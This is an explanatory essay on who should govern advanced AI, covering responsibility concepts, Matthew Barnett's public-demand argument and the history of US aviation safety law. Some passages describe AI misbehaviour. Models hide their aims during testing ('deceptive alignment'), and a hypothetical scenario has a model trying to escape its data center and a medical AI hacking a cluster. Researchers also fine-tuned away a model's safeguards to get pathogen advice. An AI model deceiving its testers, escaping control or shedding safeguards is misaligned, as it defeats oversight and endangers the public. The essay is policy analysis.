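# Who should govern advanced AI: society, its developers, and the argument that public demand will bring regulation

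## Who governs AI: what the question asks

AI governance means setting rules for how people build and use artificial intelligence, checking that they follow those rules, and acting when they do not. People in the field have long disagreed about who should be mainly responsible for governing the most powerful systems. One side assigns this responsibility to society, acting mostly through government, and expects public pressure to bring the necessary laws. The other assigns it first to the companies that build the systems. Both sides agree that somebody has to govern these systems, but they disagree about who would be at fault if nobody did.

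The companies that matter here are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. In *Leading AI companies*, the research group Epoch AI counts only "a handful" of organizations behind the most powerful systems. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five at the top: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The group is small partly because of the scale of computing involved. By Epoch's median estimates, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, was using about 615,000. The five companies' lead is shorter than those figures suggest, at least in hacking ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best model anyone can download, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the hacking ability that the leading closed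 models had six or seven months earlier.

Much of the evidence that these systems affect public safety comes from their developers. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates three models, including the cheapest, as "High" for biological and chemical risk. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in the same area. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that official risk assessors in Britain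 and the United States also now treat an AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. Most victims of such an attack would never have used the product or agreed to its terms.

### Four jobs

"Responsibility for governing AI" combines four jobs that different parties can hold: deciding how much risk is acceptable, doing the safety work, checking that work, and paying for harm. These jobs could be divided, for example, for a model that is useful to medical researchers but might also help someone make a pathogen.

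Before a company releases an AI model, someone has to decide how much added risk the model's benefits justify. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious person acquires a biological weapon. Older industries set explicit limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

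AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks tend to name abilities that trigger stricter safeguards instead of setting limits on the risk itself, and Koessler and colleagues thought it unclear whether the triggers keep risk to an acceptable level. Companies therefore decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable each time they release a model. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies start experimenting with explicit risk limits, while calling regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them.

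Nobody has produced the number because there are too few past incidents to estimate from and the relevant knowledge is divided. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Even with better estimates, someone would have to decide how much a life is worth, how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be where estimates remain poor. Training in machine learning gives no one special authority over those decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the definition of acceptable risk as unsolved and names affected members of the public among those who should work on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' policies and gave one of them zero on this point because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of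 risk they would accept.

Safety work means testing the model, training it to refuse dangerous requests, and building filters around it. Whoever has the model does most of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. Deciding how strict to make these safeguards is both an engineering problem and a judgment about risk. In August, the company had adjusted the biology filter on an earlier version because it was catching too many harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, after the change, the system handed biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often. The company that built the filter also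 decided how strict it should be, so it was making the judgment about risk as well as doing the safety work.

A developer can also lose some of its control over a model's safety once other people can download and retrain it. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a model from Meta to help them obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent roughly $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel, Tokson and Lin add that the instructions are not the hardest part of making such a weapon.

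The developer, outside experts or the state can do the checking. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.1, urged the company to develop new tests with third parties and to have more independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. In the European Union, the law already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks, and the EU AI Office oversees them. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, finds that the rules leave developers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report those risks. Methods, baselines and formats differ so much that results are hard to compare between companies. The regulator has the authority to check developers' work, but it depends on tests they designed.

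If someone does make the pathogen and it escapes or is released, it would be hard to determine who should pay for the harm. *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, an October 2026 analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, explains why. One company may have supplied the AI model, another the biological material, and a third may have run the experiment. An infection can spread across borders, and some losses may appear late and be hard to trace to a cause. It is uncertain which country's courts would hear the case or whose insurance would cover it. A bad enough epidemic would also cost more than any company could pay, so the public would bear the loss whatever a court decided.

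### Duty, accountability and liability

The word "responsibility" has several senses, and people in this dispute switch between them. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something goes well. Accountability is having to answer for one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. The developer of the pathogen model has forward-looking responsibility if it has a duty to make sure the model gives no dangerous help. The developer is accountable if it must explain its choices to a regulator that can fine it or stop a release, and liable if it must by law compensate the victims.

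These kinds of responsibility don't always go together. A legislature that neglects to pass a needed law has arguably failed in a forward-looking responsibility, and voters can remove its members, but people harmed by that failure usually cannot get compensation from it.

Legal theorists draw much the same line between "prospective" and "retrospective" responsibility. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* reports the legal scholar Peter Cane's view that the prospective kind matters just as much, because the law assigns responsibility to prevent harm as well as to punish it. *The Food Warden*, a study of who should answer for the safety of synthetic biology, takes a further distinction from the philosopher Robert Goodin, between a duty, which prescribes an action, and a responsibility, which prescribes an outcome. A developer might run every test in its safety framework and still release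 a model that helps someone kill people. It would have done its duty in Goodin's sense, but a framework that lists only actions leaves open whether it met its responsibility.

The same study explains why the forward-looking question comes first. On most philosophical accounts, blame requires wrongdoing, and neglecting an existing responsibility is one way to do wrong. If nobody was responsible for a task beforehand, there is much less to blame anyone for afterwards.

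### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) extended the analysis to oil spills and bank failures, and argued against the most natural excuse for people in large organizations, that someone else would have done it if they hadn't. If the excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and nobody is responsible. A developer that defends a risky release by saying a rival was about to release something similar is using the same excuse, and the same reply applies.

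Thompson thinks that investigators can trace individual fault much further than they usually try to. For instance, an executive can be at fault without having foreseen the particular mistake, if mistakes of that kind were likely. But he concedes that the damage from a great organizational failure can exceed the sum of everyone's individual faults. He therefore proposes naming particular people in advance to watch over the organization's structure and correct it, so that they can be held to account if they neglect the task. These overseers should be both independent and knowledgeable, which is hard to achieve because knowledge of an organization comes largely from experience inside it, and often from friends there. The dispute over AI involves the same difficulty, since developers have the knowledge but public bodies have a better claim to independence.

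AI increases the number of parties involved. In the pathogen case, as NTI puts it, the developer knows what the model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the project and the laboratory controls the experiment, but none of them sees the whole. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which examines how European law handles AI systems that act on a user's behalf, finds responsibility, control and knowledge scattered in the same way. Some of the most important parties, the outside firms that make the tools these agents use, often fall outside the law's main categories. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes among the causes of unaccountability the active shifting of blame onto other companies, users and the AI system itself. Participants at a Singapore roundtable, summarized by Norhashim (2026) in *Responsibility for AI*, noted that developers may want to limit their liability for how others use their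 models, while the businesses that deploy those models want to minimize their own responsibility.

In the larger dispute, AI companies and governments can also shift responsibility to each other. A company can say that setting limits is the government's job, and a government can say that only the company understands the technology. Both claims are partly true, but together they can leave no one responsible for a danger.

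### Who "society" is

In this dispute, "society" means several groups that act in different ways. Voters choose representatives and press them to act. Legislatures write statutes, and regulators turn those into detailed requirements and enforce them. Courts decide who is liable, usually after harm has occurred. Insurers can charge careless companies more or attach conditions to their coverage, and customers can switch to other companies.

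The routes differ in timing and in whom they protect. Courts can hear a claim before any legislature has passed a law about AI, and they have begun to do so. NTI lists several cases from 2026. In January Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot had contributed to a teenager's death. In March a father sued Google and its parent company, alleging that the Gemini chatbot had contributed to his son's suicide. Google replied that it had designed Gemini to discourage self-harm and that the chatbot had directed the man to crisis support. In September British Columbia alleged that OpenAI had failed to alert law enforcement to threats on its platform before a mass shooting. Customers can punish a company for a product that fails them, but they may never notice that a product that works well for them endangers other people. Legislatures and regulators matter most in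 the pathogen case, where the aim is to prevent a harm that no payment could undo, because they can impose requirements on every developer in their territory before any harm occurs.

### Two positions and two kinds of claim

The strongest case for governance by society has three parts: AI's gravest dangers fall on everyone, so everyone should have a say in how much danger to accept; only public authority can bind all the companies at once; and people who feel threatened by a technology will push their governments into acting. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017) held in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* that problems which threaten society as a whole are too large to leave to "a small group of researchers". Arbel and colleagues want the law to oversee AI as a technology, from research and development onward, as well as regulating its particular uses.

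The opposing case is that those who build a dangerous technology know the most about it, have the most control over it and can act soonest, so they are responsible for making it safe from the start, whether or not a law requires it yet.

Few people need to assign all responsibility for governing AI to either society or developers. They disagree over who has the main responsibility, and who must act when the other has not. Where people work does not determine which side they take. Honigsbaum (2026) reported in *Regulate or die!* that in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other heads of AI companies called for regulation of their own industry. A company can sincerely want the state to take over part of the work of governing AI and still have obligations to the public until it does.

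The case for society also contains two claims that need separate tests. The first is the prediction that people will want protection as AI's dangers become visible, and that governments will respond with regulation. This is the public-demand argument, which Matthew Barnett made in the 2023 essay *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. The second is the moral claim that society should be the one to govern AI. Either can be true without the other. Legislatures might regulate AI heavily even if the primary duty belonged to developers. Or society might have the right to decide but never use it, because voters put other issues first or because the industry lobbies successfully. Past technologies, opinion polls and the record of legislation can test the prediction, but they cannot settle the moral claim, which depends on who bears the risk, who consented to it and who has the power to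 reduce it.

Confusing who should govern AI with who will govern it leads to bad arguments. Even if regulation is coming, developers can leave safety to the regulators only if the rules arrive before the harm and cover the right dangers. It also doesn't follow that society will decide just because it ought to. Similarly, saying that companies ought to carry the first duty doesn't mean predicting that they will. Someone could believe that developers owe the public a great deal but expect them to deliver little of it, which would be a reason to want a law.

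## The argument that the public will demand regulation

Written out in full, the public-demand argument has five steps:

1. AI's dangers become visible gradually, through failures small enough to recover from.
2. People care about their own safety.
3. When they see the danger, they demand protection.
4. Governments respond with rules.
5. The rules reduce the danger.

Only the second step is an assumption, and hardly anyone disputes it. The first is a prediction about technology, because it depends on how fast AI improves and on whether dangerous models fail in small ways before large ones. The third and fourth are predictions about politics. People can care about their safety without voting on it, and a government can fail to act on a public demand. The fifth is also a prediction, though it is easy to assume that having a rule means having less danger.

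Each step also depends on the ones before it. If each of the four predictions had an illustrative 80% chance of coming true once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be about 41%. Someone can therefore find every step likely and still doubt that public demand will make AI safe. However, a government may also regulate for its own reasons, without any public demand.

### Barnett and the "inattentive humanity"

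Matthew Barnett posted *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* on 1 November 2023, for readers who already worried about AI. Many of them were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Barnett thought their scenarios shared a hidden premise, which he called the "assumption of an inattentive humanity." In these scenarios, most people don't notice the danger, and serious regulation arrives only if a small group of safety researchers does something dramatic.

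One of his examples was a scenario Marius Hobbhahn had published the year before. In it, someone uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people. Another model tries to escape from its data center, and a medical AI hacks a large computer cluster and tries to contact people for an unexplained experiment. The public forgets all this as quickly as it forgot the oil spills of the 2010s.

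Stefan Schubert, who had written about this kind of forecast before, found the public's reaction implausible. People understand oil spills, so one spill doesn't make them expect many more. A death caused by a new, poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would alarm them much more, because they would wonder what the next version might do.

In 2016 Schubert had named the general mistake "sleepwalk bias", the tendency of forecasters to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. His examples included the Y2K computer bug and Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution. Schubert suggested that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and because forecasters often confuse a prediction with a warning about what will happen if nobody acts. He claimed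 only that the bias is a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic, and he accepted that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disasters. One reader offered climate change as an example.

Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI safety, and Britain was hosting an international summit on it. Prominent scientists had signed a statement warning of extinction, thousands had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models, and Congress had held a hearing. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects. Barnett therefore expected regulation to become stricter and broader as AI grew more capable and people became more afraid of losing control of it.

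Barnett gives three reasons for this confidence. People think ahead and often, though not always, listen to well-informed experts. AI's abilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years, so researchers will have time to study each model's risks and demonstrate how it can fail. And people naturally care about not being killed by AI.

The second reason matters most because the others help only if there is time to react. Barnett accepted that society would have no reason to regulate AI if it stayed hidden in small labs until it suddenly became overwhelming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI, described something like this in 2011 as "a brain in a box in a basement." By 2023, when companies were releasing powerful models to the public, Barnett considered this scenario very unlikely.

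Barnett then applied the argument to "deceptive alignment," in which a model behaves well during tests while concealing other aims. He had asked Oliver Habryka which policies governments would never adopt, and Habryka named any testing system robust to deceptive alignment. Barnett disagreed, giving a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. If AI transformed the world before then, he put the probability at 75–94%.

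Barnett gave specific examples of such requirements. Testers could run the model in a detailed simulation, or alter its internal settings to get it "drunk" and then question it. They could use a second model as a lie detector, examine the first model's inner workings for hidden motives, or create many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one would expose the rest. Barnett didn't claim that any of these methods would be foolproof. He expected that if deception proved very hard to detect, evidence of this would accumulate and regulators would adjust.

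Barnett concluded from this forecast that safety advocates should do less to stir up the public. If substantial regulation is coming anyway, they can do more good by making it "thoughtful and well-targeted." As a warning, he cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. It banned people from breaking digital locks even when they copied nothing illegally, and some critics think it discouraged research on encryption. Barnett worried more about rules like that than about having no rules. He also wanted advocates to look for problems that regulation might miss, such as a slow drift in the values of future AI systems.

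### The missing fire alarm

Barnett was answering a view best known from a 2017 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that there is "no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence," meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, and students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

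Yudkowsky thought people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps, even though it is often false, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argued that AI would produce many warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm. When a program beats the world's best players at Go, for example, skeptics can always say that Go turned out to be easier than people thought. Even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky therefore expected no sign that everyone would accept until the AI itself was running.

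The events of 2023 count against the broadest reading of this essay, since governments did react to early signs of danger. But Yudkowsky's claim was narrower than the assumption Barnett attacked. Yudkowsky was arguing mainly against people who wanted to put off AI safety research until they had a clear signal that advanced AI was close. A legislature can require companies to test their models even if people disagree about when such AI will arrive.

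Another part of Yudkowsky's case holds up better after the events of 2023. In 2013 he argued, in *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you*, against forecasts in which one striking event makes everyone see the truth and support the forecaster's preferred policy. His first example was the hope that rejuvenating an old mouse would lead society to demand a huge program to reverse human aging. The 2017 essay adds that institutions which have handled a problem badly rarely become competent after the next warning. These objections apply to the fourth and fifth steps, since people might notice the danger and governments might respond with the wrong rules. Barnett shared some of this worry, as his copyright example shows, but he was more confident that regulators would learn.

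### Who produced the early policies?

Barnett thought, based on the timing of the 2023 policies, that impressive new language models had prompted them and that advocates had played a smaller part. Several readers who commented on his essay gave advocates more credit. Ulrik Horn suggested that governments were moving partly because effective altruists had funded and staffed organizations working on AI. He cited a ranking of think tanks that placed two of these organizations above Chatham House, a much older institute, on AI. Siebe Rozendal warned against relying on the ranking but agreed with the general point. He said years of groundwork had made it easy for respected scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to read the arguments and go public with their concerns. If they are right, telling advocates to ease off because regulation is coming anyway could prevent that regulation.

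Another reader proposed testing this argument by looking at governments that these advocates hardly influenced. China had already regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and in 2023 it added rules for generative AI that required companies to test their models' outputs for misbehavior. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before fears of an AI catastrophe had spread widely. Governments are evidently willing to regulate AI to some degree without pressure from people worried about extinction, as Barnett had argued.

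China is good evidence that governments will regulate AI, but weaker evidence that they'll do it because the public asks, or that they'll start with the most serious dangers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), China's first two sets of AI rules came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Communist Party's main internet regulator. National elections played no part, and the rules dealt with matters an internet regulator already cared about. An expert committee under China's science ministry had called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control, but Carnegie notes that its document was a form of soft law and didn't necessarily reflect the leadership's views.

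The American and British events on Barnett's list have a similar weakness, because presidents, ministers, legislators, scientists and executives produced nearly all of them. They show that leaders can become alarmed quickly, but they provide little evidence of what happens when ordinary people make demands. The public's absence was partly the safety movement's own choice. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the movement's traditional work as excluding the public "by design," and urges advocates to give up some control of their message now that people have begun to act on their own worries about AI.

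Some advocates have since turned to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a drive to spread concern about superintelligent AI by sponsoring social media posts and working with popular video makers. It included an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley whose members had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. Public demand that advocates help organize can still be sincere and influence politicians, but their involvement makes it harder to tell what would have happened by default. Barnett saw little value in forecasting a world without these advocates, because they were almost certain to keep intervening.

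### Would ordinary regulation be enough?

Greg Colbourn's objection would stand even if every political prediction came true. Barnett had considered whether making AI safe might be too difficult for normal regulation, so that governments would have to halt development worldwide, but he saw no strong evidence for this. Colbourn replied that he saw no strong evidence against it, since he thought disaster was the default outcome of building artificial general intelligence. He was troubled that a moratorium was not under consideration at the British summit. He estimated that people were accepting a risk of around 10% that such AI would cause a catastrophe, at least 1,000 times the risk they would accept from nuclear power.

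The two men disagreed mostly about AI itself, and evidence about voters can't settle that disagreement. Someone who expects testing and repair to solve safety problems will see the 2023 policies as a promising start, while someone who expects the first serious failure to leave no chance of recovery will see them as nearly irrelevant, however popular they are.

Barnett's forecast doesn't settle the question either, because it is about what the rules will require. A government can require the best available tests for deception even if those tests are poor. One reader bet that the forecast would come true, but thought the problem of detecting and fixing deceptive models would probably still be mostly unsolved in 2035.

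Sammy Martin was more hopeful. He pointed out that Britain's new AI Safety Institute already planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, although nobody had yet observed deceptive alignment. Martin thought this disproved the idea that governments would ignore the problem. Harrison Durland asked how often "political gesturing and talking" leads to real action. He feared that governments would delay or weaken their plans, or divert them to lesser risks, before moving on to the next crisis.

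### What became of the signs

Durland's worry proved well founded in the United States. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress has not passed the general framework for advanced AI that many people expected after the 2023 hearings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who testified at one of them, said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something." He blamed the speed of the technology and the difficulty of getting Congress to do anything big.

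The federal government still examines some advanced models before release, and officials may get access for up to 30 days. But developers take part voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it submitted GPT-6 Astra, and Axios reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework behind the process.

The mood also changed outside the United States. *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, is by one of only four members, out of thirty, who focused on safety on a Canadian government task force on AI strategy. The others were there to talk about growth. Britain kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The reversal was far from complete, though, because the European Union and some American states adopted binding rules.

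Barnett told critics that his claim was about the trajectory of policy, not whether the policies of 2023 were sufficient. Governments had written those policies when AI had little effect on the world, he argued, and would tighten them as the effect grew. Over the next three years, AI became far more capable, but the main binding federal measure in America disappeared. The expectation of steadily stricter rules failed in that case, though 2035 is still some way off and the published essay still includes the 60–90% range.

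Other forecasters have given mixed answers. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) showed a forecast of about 35% that the federal government would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. Bettors on Manifold, a site that uses play money, thought regulation was more likely in the longer run. In February 2026, a question listed beside Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* stood at 82%. It closely matches Barnett's forecast and concerns American rules for uncovering AI deception before 2035. Yet in May, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave only a 26% chance of a new binding federal requirement during 2026. These markets are small and their questions are worded differently, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But it is consistent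 to expect regulation eventually and doubt that it will come soon, and because AI is moving so fast, the delay may matter more than the eventual law.

### Safer societies and the comparison with aviation

Even if the events of 2023 were a poor guide, there may be deeper reasons to expect the public to demand regulation. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, gives one in The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and many early X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation. People made these technologies safer by learning from disasters. During the twentieth century the public increasingly called for precautions in advance, and companies now test self-driving cars far more than anyone tested the first cars.

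Crawford thinks part of this change happened because life became safer. When cholera or a mine collapse could kill you any day, one more danger mattered less. Now that everyday risks are so low, people expect a new technology to be just as safe from the start, which Crawford considers rational. He thinks fear of AI spread so suddenly because people had always been ready to believe that technology could be dangerous, but most of them didn't believe AI would work. Once they saw a working system, they needed almost no convincing that it could be dangerous.

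This supports the third step, but other evidence in Crawford's essay complicates it. In 1820s Britain, when life was much more dangerous, railway proposals met enormous opposition. Before any passenger locomotive service existed, one commentator wanted Parliament to limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. Low background risk therefore can't be the only reason people demand regulation. Crawford also warns that people who want to block competitors may join those who sincerely fear a technology, and that excessive caution has held back nuclear power and medical treatments. Strong public demand could therefore produce strict rules that don't address the worst dangers.

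Aviation is the most common example, because flying began as dangerous and became very safe under heavy regulation. People use it in very different ways in the AI debate. MIT AeroAstro, the university's aeronautics department, comes closest to making the historical claim. It describes the many fatal crashes of the 1920s, presents the Air Commerce Act of 1926 as a response to them, and draws a parallel with AI. The crashes and the law correspond to the first and fourth steps, but this sequence doesn't show that public demand produced the law.

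Others recommend aviation as a model for AI. In 2024, according to Windows Central, Altman argued that an international agency should test AI the way we test airplanes, because an agency could keep up with the technology better than a written law. He said that when he gets on an airplane, he just assumes it will be safe. Mukunda (2025), in *How to Regulate AI?*, answers "Like Airlines" in the title. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) recommends that AI professionals borrow aviation's training and standards, and not "wait for a tragedy" before doing so. The advice not to wait makes sense only if safety might otherwise come too late.

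Gizmodo reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought regulating AI so early would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. He expected engineers to do most of the work of making AI safe, refining it gradually as they had cars and airplanes. On his account, regulation could wait until there was something definite to regulate. The comparison assumes that people would survive AI's early failures. A reader on one forum answered an earlier version of it by imagining an airplane whose first crash would destroy mankind.

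No single author both argues that visible plane crashes led to public demand, then legislation, then safer flying, and predicts the same course for AI. Barnett comes closest to the general prediction, but he says only that society has regulated "many previous technologies" and doesn't work through the history. *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, a Financial Times column republished by Female Invest, argues instead that societies take ages to notice a new technology's harms and even longer to attempt cautious regulation. It cites carbon dioxide, which an American scientist was already studying in 1856. Aviation could support either view, depending on who asked for its safety rules and how many people had died by then.

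## Aviation: who asked for safety rules, and what the rules did

Most of the first people to ask for federal air safety rules in the United States sold airplanes or airline tickets. Public anger after crashes mattered more later, when crashes exposed gaps in existing rules.

### The law the industry wanted

For two decades after the Wright brothers first flew in 1903, American pilots needed no license and nobody had to inspect their aircraft. Many pilots were barnstormers, who performed stunts at county fairs. In 1923 alone they had 179 accidents, which killed 85 people, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*. Barnstormers feared they couldn't operate under regulation, and they resisted federal licensing. Manufacturers wanted it, because people who associated flying with death wouldn't buy airline tickets. The official account, the FAA's *Brief History*,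 agrees that Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 at the industry's urging. (The FAA, or Federal Aviation Administration, is the modern American regulator.)

The general public was harder to interest. Downs writes in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* that Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, flooded people with aviation statistics but failed to rouse them. Many distrusted the aircraft makers because of their poor production record in the First World War. Defenders of states' rights didn't want federal rules at all, and several bills failed in Congress.

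Two events in 1925 changed this. Congress handed airmail routes to private contractors, which brought large investors into aviation. Then a Navy airship crashed in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell, a war hero who wanted an independent air force, accused the government of criminal neglect. President Coolidge, anxious not to lose control of the issue, appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow. The board heard 99 witnesses and reported in just over a month. Coolidge signed the Act on 20 May 1926. The disaster that helped produce the law was a military one, and the quarrel it started was largely about who should run the armed forces' aircraft.

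MIT AeroAstro's version, in which the fatal crashes of the 1920s led to the Act, is therefore incomplete. The deaths mattered a good deal, but mainly because they scared off customers, and the manufacturers took that problem to Congress. Danger can lead to regulation in this way, through commercial pressure, without voters demanding it.

The first rules came out on 31 December 1926. They required licenses for pilots, mechanics and aircraft used in commerce between states, with a $500 fine for failing to apply. MacCracken, the official who issued them, had also been the main architect of the Act, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. He had helped to found a national aviation association, and his office was ordered to promote flying as well as regulate it.

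### What the crashes added

The conflict between those two jobs appeared almost immediately. The Act required the government to publish the causes of accidents. MacCracken's office did so at first, but switched to publishing statistics twice a year after pilots, manufacturers and operators protested. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) traces the resulting fight through newspapers, magazines and the Congressional Record. In January 1930 an airliner crash killed sixteen people, and the airline assigned its own vice president, Charles Lindbergh, to investigate. Days later another company's employees destroyed the wreckage of a fatal crash and threatened the photographers who came to see it. A government inspection supervisor had given permission to dismantle the plane, explaining, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public."

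Officials had some better reasons for secrecy. They thought witnesses would speak more freely in private, and one senator described a crash that inspectors couldn't explain until a friend of the dead pilot confided that the two men had been drinking. But the department had shared some of its findings with airlines while withholding them from victims' families, which made the policy hard to defend. In May 1930 the Senate voted 42 to 23 to demand the causes of every accident since 1926.

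On 31 March 1931 a TWA airliner lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing all eight people aboard. One of them was Knute Rockne, the Notre Dame football coach and one of the most famous men in the country. Issues in Science and Technology credits public grief with forcing the government to release all its accident reports. That is broadly fair, but the policy of withholding them was already failing. In August 1930 the head of the aviation office had admitted that its position was "rapidly becoming untenable." Senators and editors had applied most of the pressure before Rockne died, and they wanted the government to obey a law Congress had passed in 1926.

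Four years later, on 6 May 1935, Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico died when a TWA plane crashed in Missouri. According to Aviation Week's *Mandate*, angry members of Congress pushed for investigations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Safety in the air* (1936) dealt largely with that accident. Time's *Transport Safety Search* described five days of almost unanimous condemnation of the government's Bureau of Air Commerce, which one Senate investigator accused of economizing "to a hazardous extent." Five more major crashes in a single December and January kept up the pressure. Time's *Transport* called those the grimmest two months in American flying history.

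Even so, Congress didn't pass the Civil Aeronautics Act until June 1938, three years after Cutting's death, and safety was only one of its purposes. Wallin (2023), in *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*, says the airlines themselves approached the government because three agencies with overlapping powers were making their business difficult. The Act gave the government control over routes and fares, which protected existing airlines from new competitors, and set up an independent Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. In 1940 President Roosevelt abolished the board and gave its work to a larger body that also wrote safety rules.

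The collision over the Grand Canyon comes closest to the sequence in the public-demand argument. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided in uncongested airspace, killing all 128 people aboard. Air traffic had more than doubled since the war, and the government had done little about the risk of collisions. "The American public is shocked by this terrible tragedy," Representative Oren Harris said in a newsreel interview that Ronan (2026) quotes in *America 250*. But two years passed with no new agency. In the spring of 1958, military and civil aircraft collided twice, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill on 21 May, and President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, three months after the bill was introduced but nearly 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision.

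The clearest case of ordinary people changing aviation law came half a century later. On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407, a regional flight operated under Continental's name, crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The victims' families campaigned in Washington for stricter pilot standards. PBS's *Continental 3407* records that the House passed a bill they supported by 409 votes to 11 that October, and President Obama signed a version of it on 1 August 2010. The chairman of the House Aviation Subcommittee called it the strongest aviation safety law in 50 years and said its passage owed "a great deal" to the families. According to Frontline's *Airline Safety*, the law raised the flight experience an airline pilot needed from 250 hours to 1,500.

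The contest continued after the law passed. The families soon accused an advisory committee of trying to let classroom training replace some of those hours. The Families of Continental Flight 3407's *11 Senators, 7 Representatives Urge Babbitt, FAA Not to Weaken Safety Legislation* (2010) described the committee as "dominated by the airlines and special interests." New rules on pilot fatigue and training missed their deadline, and Gavett's *Flight 3407 Families Take On the Airline Lobby* (2011) reported that at least 44 airline lobbyists had met administration officials that July and August. Years later, AviationPros' *After 50 Died in Clarence, Flight 3407 Families Made Flying Safer* reported that SkyWest was seeking to reclassify some flights as charters so it could hire co-pilots with as few as 190 hours.

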